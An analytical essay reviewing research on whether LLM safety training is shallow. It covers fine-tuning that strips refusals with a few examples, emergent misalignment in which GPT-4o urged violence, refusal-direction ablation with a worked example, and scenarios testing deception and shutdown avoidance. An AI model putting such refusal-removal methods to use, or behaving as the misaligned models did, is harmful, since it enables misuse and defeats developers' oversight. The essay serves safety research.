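# Shallow safety training as an argument for building safety into AI models earlier

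## How models are taught to refuse, and the argument for starting earlier

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict how a text continues. Companies turn such models into assistants and train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or building a weapon. Most of this refusal training comes late, when the model already has nearly all of its knowledge and skill. Since 2023, researchers have found many easy ways to remove the refusals. Some of them conclude that developers should build safety in earlier, through the data used in the first training stage or the architecture (the layout of the network). The experimental support for that conclusion is less clear than it looks, because "safety training is shallow" can mean at least four things, and the ease of removing late training does not prove that earlier training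 would be hard to remove.

### From text predictor to assistant

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, then the step repeats. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters or weights, so that the tokens the trainers want become more probable.

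The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models are a convenient example because the institute publishes their data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, academic PDFs and similar material. The result is a base model, which continues text whether or not the continuation is an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model adds George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the rights of plant breeders.

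The next stage is midtraining, which is shorter and uses selected, higher-quality data. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, report that leading systems use it widely, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. The stages also overlap in practice. For example, the Olmo team put instructions and worked reasoning into its midtraining data to prepare the model for later training.

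Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example requests with good answers and the model learns to predict the answers. Developers then train the model on preferences, for which there are two main methods.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or trial and error. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer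 relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

Both methods try to maximize the same quantity:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning produced that starting model, so the penalty does not tie the assistant directly to the base model. But preference training in its usual form is designed to stay near its starting point, which makes it less surprising when late training changes little.

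*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for two open models, SmolLM3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The midtraining row includes the extra stage in which both models learn to handle long documents.

| Stage | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 trillion | 5.93 trillion |
| Midtraining | 3.2 trillion | 150 billion |
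| Post-training | 37.5 billion | 45 billion |

Post-training accounts for about 0.3% of training tokens for SmolLM3 and 0.7% for Olmo 3. Its share of training time is larger. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, post-training took about 9 of 56 days, partly because the team ran each step several times to find good settings.

Refusal training happens in that last stage. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version, safety datasets supply about 110,000 of the 2.15 million supervised fine-tuning prompts and about 27,000 of the 260,000 prompts in the DPO step. The final reinforcement learning step uses general chat, mathematics and code. Commercial developers disclose much less, but they appear to follow the same order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes pretraining first, then further training to make the model an assistant with the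 company's chosen values. It also mentions filtering data throughout training, so the early stages include some safety measures. Services may also put separate filters around a model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, but these are not part of what the model has learned.

### Four meanings of "shallow"

The most common technical use of "shallow" concerns the first tokens of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) credits this use to Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who argued that safety training can produce refusals by changing the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens. The trained model's probabilities become more like the base model's further into an answer. If an answer gets past its opening without a refusal, the training does little to make the model refuse later.

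Other researchers call safety shallow when it depends on a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one finding that 50 attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) mediate safety in Llama models, and another that 5% of neurons account for over 90% of the causal effect. The best-known result of this kind is that removing a single direction from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) suppresses refusal.

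In a third sense, safety is shallow if a little further training undoes it. In a fourth, it is shallow because post-training teaches a model to decline requests but leaves in place the facts and methods it learned in pretraining. As Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Pretraining*, "alignment is *not* unlearning".

Papers often treat these as one property. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the first few tokens, a small fraction of neurons, and the single direction as if each were further evidence that post-training is shallow in the same way. They may share a cause, but the paper's own model shows that safety can extend well beyond the first tokens and still be quick to undo. The researchers trained it from pretraining onward to pause at intervals and judge whether the text so far was safe, and it held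 up well when an attacker wrote the opening of its answer. It also resisted harmful fine-tuning as long as the developer could mix in some safety data and control how the model ran. Without those two protections, the share of harmful requests it answered after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%.

Evidence from inside the network does not settle the question of knowledge either. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* cites work that located a model's recognition of harm in the user's request and its refusal just after the request. A model that has lost its refusals may therefore still represent a request as harmful. Some explanations hold that safety training changes outputs but leaves the underlying representations largely alone. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), classes all such explanations as hypotheses tied to particular models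 and interventions.

The two problems have different remedies. If the only problem is that refusals depend on the first few tokens, developers could try to fix it in post-training by teaching the model to recover partway through a harmful answer. But if the problem is that the model has dangerous knowledge at all, training it to refuse more reliably will not help, and developers have to either keep the knowledge out from the start or try to erase it afterwards.

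### The argument in premises

Written out, the case for starting earlier runs roughly like this:

1. People who can alter a model, or in some cases only write its prompts, can remove late safety training cheaply.
2. It is this easy to remove because it comes late and changes little.
3. Commitments that developers place earlier, in pretraining or in the architecture, would be harder to remove.
4. The cost of placing them there is acceptable.

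So developers should build safety in earlier.

Most of the published experiments test premise (1), and the evidence for it is strong. That evidence shows that refusals are easy to remove, but the later premises depend on why, which it doesn't establish. Further training may overwrite any behaviour that the new data contradicts, no matter when the model learned it, in which case early commitments would be lost too. Or the amount of safety data may matter more than its timing. In Olmo 3 the safety examples are both late and few, and a developer who used a hundred times as many might get durable refusals without changing pretraining. A fair test would hold the amount and kind of safety data fixed, vary only when the model sees it, and then attack every version in the same way. Such tests are expensive because each version needs its own training run.

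Premise (3) could fail even if (2) is true. After a model learns a commitment at the start of pretraining, it trains on trillions of tokens of other text, which might erode the commitment just as fine-tuning does. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) sets out the intuitions that safety data introduced too late may have a superficial effect that is easy to remove, and that data introduced too early may interfere with training before the model has learned basic linguistic structure.

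As for (4), one drawback of starting earlier is that mistakes can take longer to fix. The larger Olmo 3 model took 56 days to train, and about 47 of those went to pretraining and midtraining. A developer who finds a mistake in the post-training data can repeat days of work, but a mistake that goes back to the first stage may mean repeating most of the run. The other drawbacks are lost ability and needless refusals, and only experiments can show how large those are.

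### Who makes it, and how far they go

Maini and colleagues state the argument most directly. They call post-training methods "brittle" and say that unsafe patterns learned in pretraining "are hard to remove". They instead change the pretraining data in several ways, an approach that "builds safety into the model from the start", and report that attacks on the resulting model succeed far less often. Their reasoning relies mainly on the fourth meaning of shallow, that the knowledge stays in place, which gives them a reason to act early even if refusals are durable. This reasoning is somewhat at odds with their method, though, because they rewrite much of the harmful text in order to keep the information in it.

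Sam and colleagues start from the other meanings, citing the first-tokens result and the damage that harmless fine-tuning does to refusals. They say such weaknesses "have motivated a shift toward integrating safety directly into pretraining". That is a fair description of the field, but the two papers are not independent, because all five people who wrote the later one also co-wrote the earlier one. In their experiments, the best time to begin depended on how the model was run and tested, which complicates the rule that earlier is better.

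Li and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, write that safety training confined to post-training "may remain shallow and fragile". They agree that it should start earlier but think cleaning the data is not enough, because a model can combine harmless facts to work out harmful answers. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) proposes adding safety data between pretraining and post-training, so that developers would not have to retrain a model from scratch.

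All of these researchers would keep post-training. Maini and colleagues object only to relying on it alone, and Li and colleagues need a matching form of it for their method to work. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) explicitly describe early training as "a complement to post-training" and alignment as "a full-stack strategy spanning pretraining and post-training". Their test measures behaviour other than refusal, using 4,174 short scenarios in which an AI system must choose between an acceptable action and a tempting bad one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data made the bad choices much rarer, and much of that effect survived post-training. This is good evidence that early data shapes what a model tends to do, but weaker evidence on whether it makes a model's refusals harder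 to remove deliberately.

### How researchers score refusal

Nearly all the evidence on removal relies on the attack success rate. Researchers give a model a fixed set of harmful requests while trying to get past its safeguards, and the rate is the share that it answers harmfully. Several groups use the same public sets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Base models do not yet hold conversations, so Maini and colleagues built a version of the test in which the model has to continue the beginning of a harmful text.

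Researchers then have to decide which answers count as successful attacks. The simpler method is to search for stock phrases of apology and count every answer without one. The more common method now is an automated judge, a second language model that checks whether the answer complies with the request. Li and colleagues report both, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The two can disagree when, for example, fine-tuning has damaged a model so badly that it rambles. A phrase search counts the rambling as a successful attack, but a good judge does not. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on either measure, so careful researchers also test the model on harmless requests and count how many it refuses.

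The main weakness of the attack success rate is that it depends heavily on the test. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that it varies with what the attacker may do, how many attempts the attacker gets and who judges the answers, and that organizations make different choices about all three. If one try succeeds 5% of the time and the tries are independent, at least one of twenty tries will succeed about 64% of the time. What the attacker may do matters even more. Li and colleagues found that an ordinary safety-trained model had an attack success rate close to zero when they simply asked for harmful help, and above 75% after harmful fine-tuning. Readers can therefore learn little about which model is safer by comparing a rate of 10% in one paper with 40% in another, unless both papers attacked in the same way and judged by the same standard.

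## Fine-tuning experiments: how little further training removes refusal

Much of the research on how easily further training undoes refusals follows from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight chat model, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model that OpenAI kept on its own servers but let customers fine-tune by uploading data. Both companies had put a lot of work into making these models safe. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5, before and after fine-tuning.

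| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no harmful content (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

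The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, removed most of its refusals, and raised its average score from 1.13 to 4.75. The ten-example run for Llama updated the weights only five times. Researchers later analysed a similar run of six updates token by token. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had generalized from a handful of examples to many kinds of harmful requests.

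OpenAI could in principle screen out openly harmful uploads, so Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained no harmful content but encouraged general obedience. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged these examples, and fine-tuning on them weakened safety about as much as fine-tuning on openly harmful ones. This result needs careful interpretation because the test repeated wording from the training examples, although that wording alone had not been enough to get past the original models' safeguards.

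Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, datasets used to make models more helpful, did much less damage, but a customer could do this damage by accident. Safety weakened more for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other requests. The researchers suggest that the original safety data may have covered these categories less well. If so, part of the fragility comes from how much safety data the developers used, regardless of when in training the model saw it.

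Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". They listed changes to pretraining among the possible remedies, but warned that these could not completely prevent the problem.

### Whether the effect has shrunk

People who set out to remove the safeguards from open-weight models can still do so. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra training meant to resist tampering. It counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, because a model too damaged to be useful is less of a threat. All 21 could still be made to give seriously harmful answers, and first tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. Training on harmless data again weakened the safeguards less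 than training on harmful data.

That milder damage has also persisted in more recent models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight newer chat models on five ordinary datasets, repeating the runs to get 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the median rise was 22 points, compared with 26 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16 for Llama-2 in 2023. The tests and training methods differ too much to establish a trend, but there is no sign of much improvement.

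Much less is public about closed models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) mentions a 2024 result in which researchers removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. There seem to be no comparable outside measurements of today's leading closed models, so the remaining evidence is whatever fine-tuning tests the developers publish.

### Why harmless data does damage

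Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations but tested neither. The first is forgetting. Ordinary training data contains few or no refusals, so nothing reinforces refusal while the weights change. The second is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. If the assistant in the new data always does what the user asks, training on it may make the model more compliant in general, even with requests it used to refuse.

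The kind of data matters, which favours the second explanation. Cao and colleagues made most of their fine-tuned versions with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Across seven of their models, training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, training on Dolly in 18, and training on a set of programming instructions in 15. Medical exam questions and school maths problems mostly left refusal intact. The exception was OLMo-2 13B, where the maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points, and it is hard to see how maths problems would teach a model to put helpfulness first.

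Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested more directly whether conflict between the new data and safety contributes to the damage. They chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights looked least like that of harmful data. After training on these, Llama 3.1 8B and two variants with extra refusal training answered 53% to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. A second way of choosing the examples helped less. Conflict therefore seems to make the damage worse, but a lot of damage occurs even when there is little conflict.

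Forgetting is harder to test because it could mean that the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it still does but refuses less. Cao and colleagues tried to tell these apart with probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. They fitted the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. But at the last token before the answer begins, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions that now refused less, compared with 87% in the others.

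Some change at that point is normal. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also did worse there after fine-tuning. But the harm probe's results followed the loss of refusal much more closely. Probes show what information is present in a model, not whether the model uses it, and the earlier reading also weakened somewhat on requests from unfamiliar sources. Still, there is fairly good evidence that these models kept the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Fine-tuning changed the step from that distinction to a refusal. The models may have forgotten that step, or the new data may have overridden it, and the probe results can't be used to tell which.

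Adding refusals to the new data helps up to a point. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with their 100 harmful ones, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that scored 5 fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. When they fine-tuned on Alpaca, adding safety examples lowered the share from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original model's 5.5%.

### Emergent misalignment

Further training can change more than refusal. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour can cause unrelated bad behaviours, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model suggested violence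 as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

A model that has only lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, but an emergently misaligned model can give harmful advice in response to an innocent question, so a filter that looks for harmful requests would miss that advice. The result also extends the case against late training, because it suggests that a fairly short fine-tuning run can change a model's general tendencies as well as its willingness to refuse. Tice and colleagues tried to shape those tendencies with their documents about well-behaved AI systems.

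Emergent misalignment occurs less reliably than the loss of refusal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models, and only two, both very large, became misaligned consistently. It is also unclear how much of the measured effect comes from the bad data. In *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, training on harmless but unusual preferences produced misaligned answers about 5% of the time, roughly the rate others had found with insecure code. Domingues and colleagues used a stricter comparison, training a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers, and found almost no misalignment in those copies. Fine-tuning alone therefore does not seem to be enough to cause misalignment, although the training answers may not have to be malicious.

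Researchers disagree about whether emergent misalignment is just safety training wearing off. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that it is. He compared a base model, its safety-trained version and a misaligned version of the safety-trained model. The base and misaligned models gave similar probabilities to a harmful answer that safety training had made very unlikely. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, report what looks like stronger evidence against this view. At OpenAI, they could use a version of GPT-4o that lacked the usual training to refuse. When they fine-tuned it on bad advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Loss of refusal training cannot explain this result, but the model had been through other post-training, and the effects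 of that may have worn off.

Wang and colleagues think that pretraining gives a model internal features for many kinds of character, and that training on bad answers strengthens the features for bad characters. They found one such feature, which they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it directly made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features with similar effects in four open models. They searched a million documents from a pretraining corpus for text connected with those features and found stories about villains and domination.

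This gives developers a reason to look at pretraining data, since the raw material for the bad behaviour seems to come from there. It does not show that a model pretrained without such stories would resist the effect. Emergent misalignment is also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues used about 200 good examples to reverse it in the model trained on insecure code.

### The missing comparisons

To conclude from these experiments that safety training is unusually shallow, one would have to know what else the same run would have changed, and whether it erased refusal or only switched it off. Three comparisons would help:

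- how fast other behaviours learned in post-training disappear
- how fast refusal comes back when someone retrains it, compared with how fast a model learns it the first time
- how fast a model loses behaviours it learned in pretraining

No study seems to have made all three on the same models, but several have made part of one.

Guo and colleagues offer the closest comparison between refusal and other late-trained behaviours. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on science questions, and then on 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's accuracy on the questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%. In versions given extra refusal training, the same number of Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to between 60% and 86%. The researchers conclude that safety is much more fragile than other abilities.

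I would not give that comparison too much weight, because Llama scored 92.6% before the extra science training and so had already learned the ability.

Alpaca also contains nothing that contradicts a correct answer about science, whereas all its examples show an assistant doing what the user asks. A fairer test would use another habit learned late in training that the new data does contradict, such as a style of answering.

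In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models further on legal and medical data and measured changes in habits such as refusal and wordiness. DPO on the legal data reduced refusal of unsafe requests by about 1% in the Qwen models and 7% in the Llama models, relative to their starting levels. It reduced the wordiness of answers by up to 6.7%. The scales are not directly comparable, but refusal does not stand out as especially fragile. With supervised fine-tuning, wordiness fell much further in Llama (36%) and Gemma (39%), but only 3% in Qwen. Late-trained habits may be easy to change in general, and refusal may just be the one people worry about.

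Refusal also comes back quickly. Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 after training on 5,000. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar recovery in Qwen 2.5 7B, whose pattern of responses to harmful requests soon matched the original model's almost exactly. This suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed refusal but left most of what it depends on in place. But if a model that had never learned to refuse could also learn it from ten examples, quick recovery would only show that refusal is easy to teach.

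*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) includes the right control, but for a different ability. The researchers fine-tuned a language model until it could no longer handle stories with a plot twist, then taught it again. It needed fewer examples than a control model and ended up better at the task. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for refusal. Such a comparison would have to account for answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad training answers differed in length. Refusals tend to be short, so length could easily make results for refusal misleading too.

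Guo and colleagues again provide the best figures on abilities learned in pretraining. After the same fine-tuning runs that damaged Llama 3.1 8B's refusals, they tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing would score 25%.

| Further training on Alpaca | Attack success rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
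| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Refusal declined first, but when the researchers trained all the weights, the exam score eventually fell almost to chance. Training with LoRA removed many of the refusals but left most of the knowledge intact, which is better evidence that refusal is the more fragile of the two. Knowledge is still an odd comparison for refusal, for the same reason as the science questions. A better comparison would be a behaviour learned in pretraining that the new data goes against.

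In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. At first the models used the dropped rules about half the time, as in the full grammar, but this soon fell almost to zero. They could still interpret the dropped rules when these appeared in the input, and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. The researchers saw a similar gap between the two losses in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

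In their simplified mathematical account, the first update pushes the model's output by

p(next token | context) in the new data − p(next token | context) in the old data

The larger this difference, the faster the behaviour changes. The expression does not depend on when the model learned the behaviour. The model loses the underlying representations more slowly, through random drift that builds up over many updates. Halving the size of each update roughly doubles the time it takes to suppress a behaviour, but roughly quadruples the time it takes to lose the representations.

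The experiment used small models and artificial rules, and it had no late-learned rules for comparison, so early learning may still offer some protection. But a behaviour learned in pretraining did disappear quickly once the new data went against it. A habit of refusing learned in pretraining might also disappear quickly, while any dangerous knowledge learned there would last much longer.

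## Activation experiments: refusal and a single internal direction

In activation experiments, researchers change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, and see whether it still refuses. This is more precise than fine-tuning, which adjusts so many weights at once that it is hard to tell afterwards what stopped the model from refusing. In many chat models, removing a single direction from the activations suppresses most refusals, and people often cite this as proof that safety training is only a thin layer on top of what the model learned earlier. The experiments require access to the model's internals, so as attacks they mainly concern open-weight models.

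### Directions and projections

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token in its input. Each layer takes in the list and adds an amount to each number, and the model uses the final list to calculate the probabilities for the next token. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and the numbers in it at any point are activations. The list has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

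Suppose the list had only two numbers, and that their average was (8, 9) for harmful requests and (5, 5) for harmless ones. The difference of the means is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, which is 5, gives a direction of length 1:

r = (0.6, 0.8)

To find how far an activation extends along r, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. For the activation (5, 5), this gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Removing the direction means subtracting 7 times r:

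(5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The remaining activation has no component along r, and its components at right angles to r are unchanged. Researchers can also add r to an activation. Adding 5 times r to (5, 5) gives (8, 9), which moves the activation for a harmless request to the average for harmful requests.

Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random almost always have a cosine near 0, so even 0.4 is far more overlap than chance would be likely to produce.

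### One direction in 13 chat models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction, based on a difference of means, that controlled refusal. Removing it sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful test requests, and adding it made the models refuse on a set of 100 harmless ones. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction plays a direct part in producing refusals, whereas removal alone could have worked by breaking something else that refusal needs.

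The models otherwise worked much as before, but they scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in seven models in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Removing the direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8 and Llama 3 8B's from 52.8 to 48.7. The loss was about 40% smaller on average when they removed directions they had found by a different method, so part of the loss came from an imprecise choice of direction.

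The results were less uniform when Arditi and colleagues used HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. For Llama-2 7B, removing the direction gave an attack success rate of 79.9% without the model's system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) but only 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. One explanation is that Llama-2's default prompt, which includes instructions to be safe, also causes refusals in a way that does not depend entirely on the same direction. Both Llama-2 figures come from the same weights and safety training, so how easily refusal can be removed depends partly on how someone runs the model.

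Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are also harder to control in this way. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested a version of Llama 8B, trained by DeepSeek to reason, on harmful requests that it normally refused every time. Pushing the activations away from refusal made the model comply with 39% of the requests when its original reasoning stayed in place, and with 70% when the researchers removed the reasoning. Refusal apparently depends partly on the written reasoning. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found no single direction whose removal stopped OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B from refusing. Most of the models in the 2024 experiments are now several generations old, and the claim that one direction controls refusal has less support for current reasoning models than it had for those.

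### How many directions there are

Even in ordinary chat models, directions other than the one Arditi and colleagues found can control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for whole regions of such directions and found what they call concept cones. A cone consists of all non-negative combinations of a few basic directions. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions. Larger Qwen models seemed to support larger cones.

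A cone could still reflect one mechanism that responds to many similar changes to the activations. To test this, the researchers needed directions that do not affect each other. Choosing directions at right angles was not enough, because removing one also weakened the other in later layers, which mix the activations. They therefore defined two directions as representationally independent only if removing either one leaves the other just as strongly present at every layer.

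They found several directions that came close to meeting this standard. Removing any one of them got past refusals more often than removing a random direction, though each new direction had a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing them together worked better than removing them separately, and removing four or more together worked better than removing the original difference of means. This suggests that several partly separate processes contribute to refusal. The researchers caution that they searched for all the directions using the same target answers, so the processes may be less distinct than they look.

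These findings correct the word "single" more than the idea that refusal is simple. Five dimensions out of several thousand is still very few.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether models refuse in the same way regardless of the reason. They calculated a direction for each of 11 categories of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The categories included hate speech, help with crime, questions with missing information, tasks the model cannot do, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to right angles.

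Adding the directions had much the same effect for almost all of them. The researchers tested this on 200 requests, half of them harmful, chosen so that each unmodified model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Adding Gemma's direction for requests that treat the model as a human being raised its refusals to 100% of the harmful requests and 97% of the harmless ones. The directions for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and Qwen, but nearly all the others made the models refuse almost everything. Overall accuracy stayed near 50%, because the models refused more requests without getting better at judging which ones to refuse.

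The style of refusal changed with the direction. Some directions produced statements about not being human, others short expressions of confusion, and others moral judgements or professional disclaimers. The researchers also broke the activations down into smaller features and found a core set that the refusal categories shared, along with many features specific to one topic or manner of refusing.

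The effect of removing a direction depended much more on where the direction came from. The table gives the share of previously refused requests that the models no longer refused after the removal. The requests came from a pool covering all the categories.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
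| Tasks the model cannot do | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues also report that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left 30% to 50% of refusals for other reasons. That is hard to reconcile with the low figures in the first row. The mixture result is easier to rely on because it is large in all three models. It may also help explain the 2024 result, since a direction averaged over varied requests will mostly capture what their refusals have in common.

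How much refusal is removed also depends on what counts as a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separated formal refusals from deflections, in which Gemma 2 9B changed the subject or softened its tone without helping. Removing one part of the refusal direction reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of responses were deflections, and the remaining 10% were something else. A search for refusal phrases would count many of those deflections as successful attacks.

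### Recognizing harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and acknowledged that it might represent something else, such as danger. The distinction matters to the argument about shallowness because removing the direction could take away a model's ability to recognize harm, or it could leave that ability intact and only stop the model from refusing when it recognizes harm.

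Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for the second possibility. They examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. When the model wrongly answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were similar to those for harmful requests it refused, but by the end of the input they looked more like those for harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The earlier activations therefore reflected whether the request was harmful, while the later ones reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

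Zhao and colleagues found a different direction at each place, and they report that the cosine between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the model refuse, so refusal rates could not distinguish their effects. The researchers therefore asked the model whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

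A reader commenting on the researchers' forum post pointed out a weakness in that test, which is that saying "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may work in a fairly superficial way, by making the model produce words that express refusal. If so, the direction would favour "No" regardless of how harmful the model judged the request to be. The test still shows that the direction does not simply make requests seem more harmful, but it is weaker evidence about whether the direction affects the model's judgement of harm at all.

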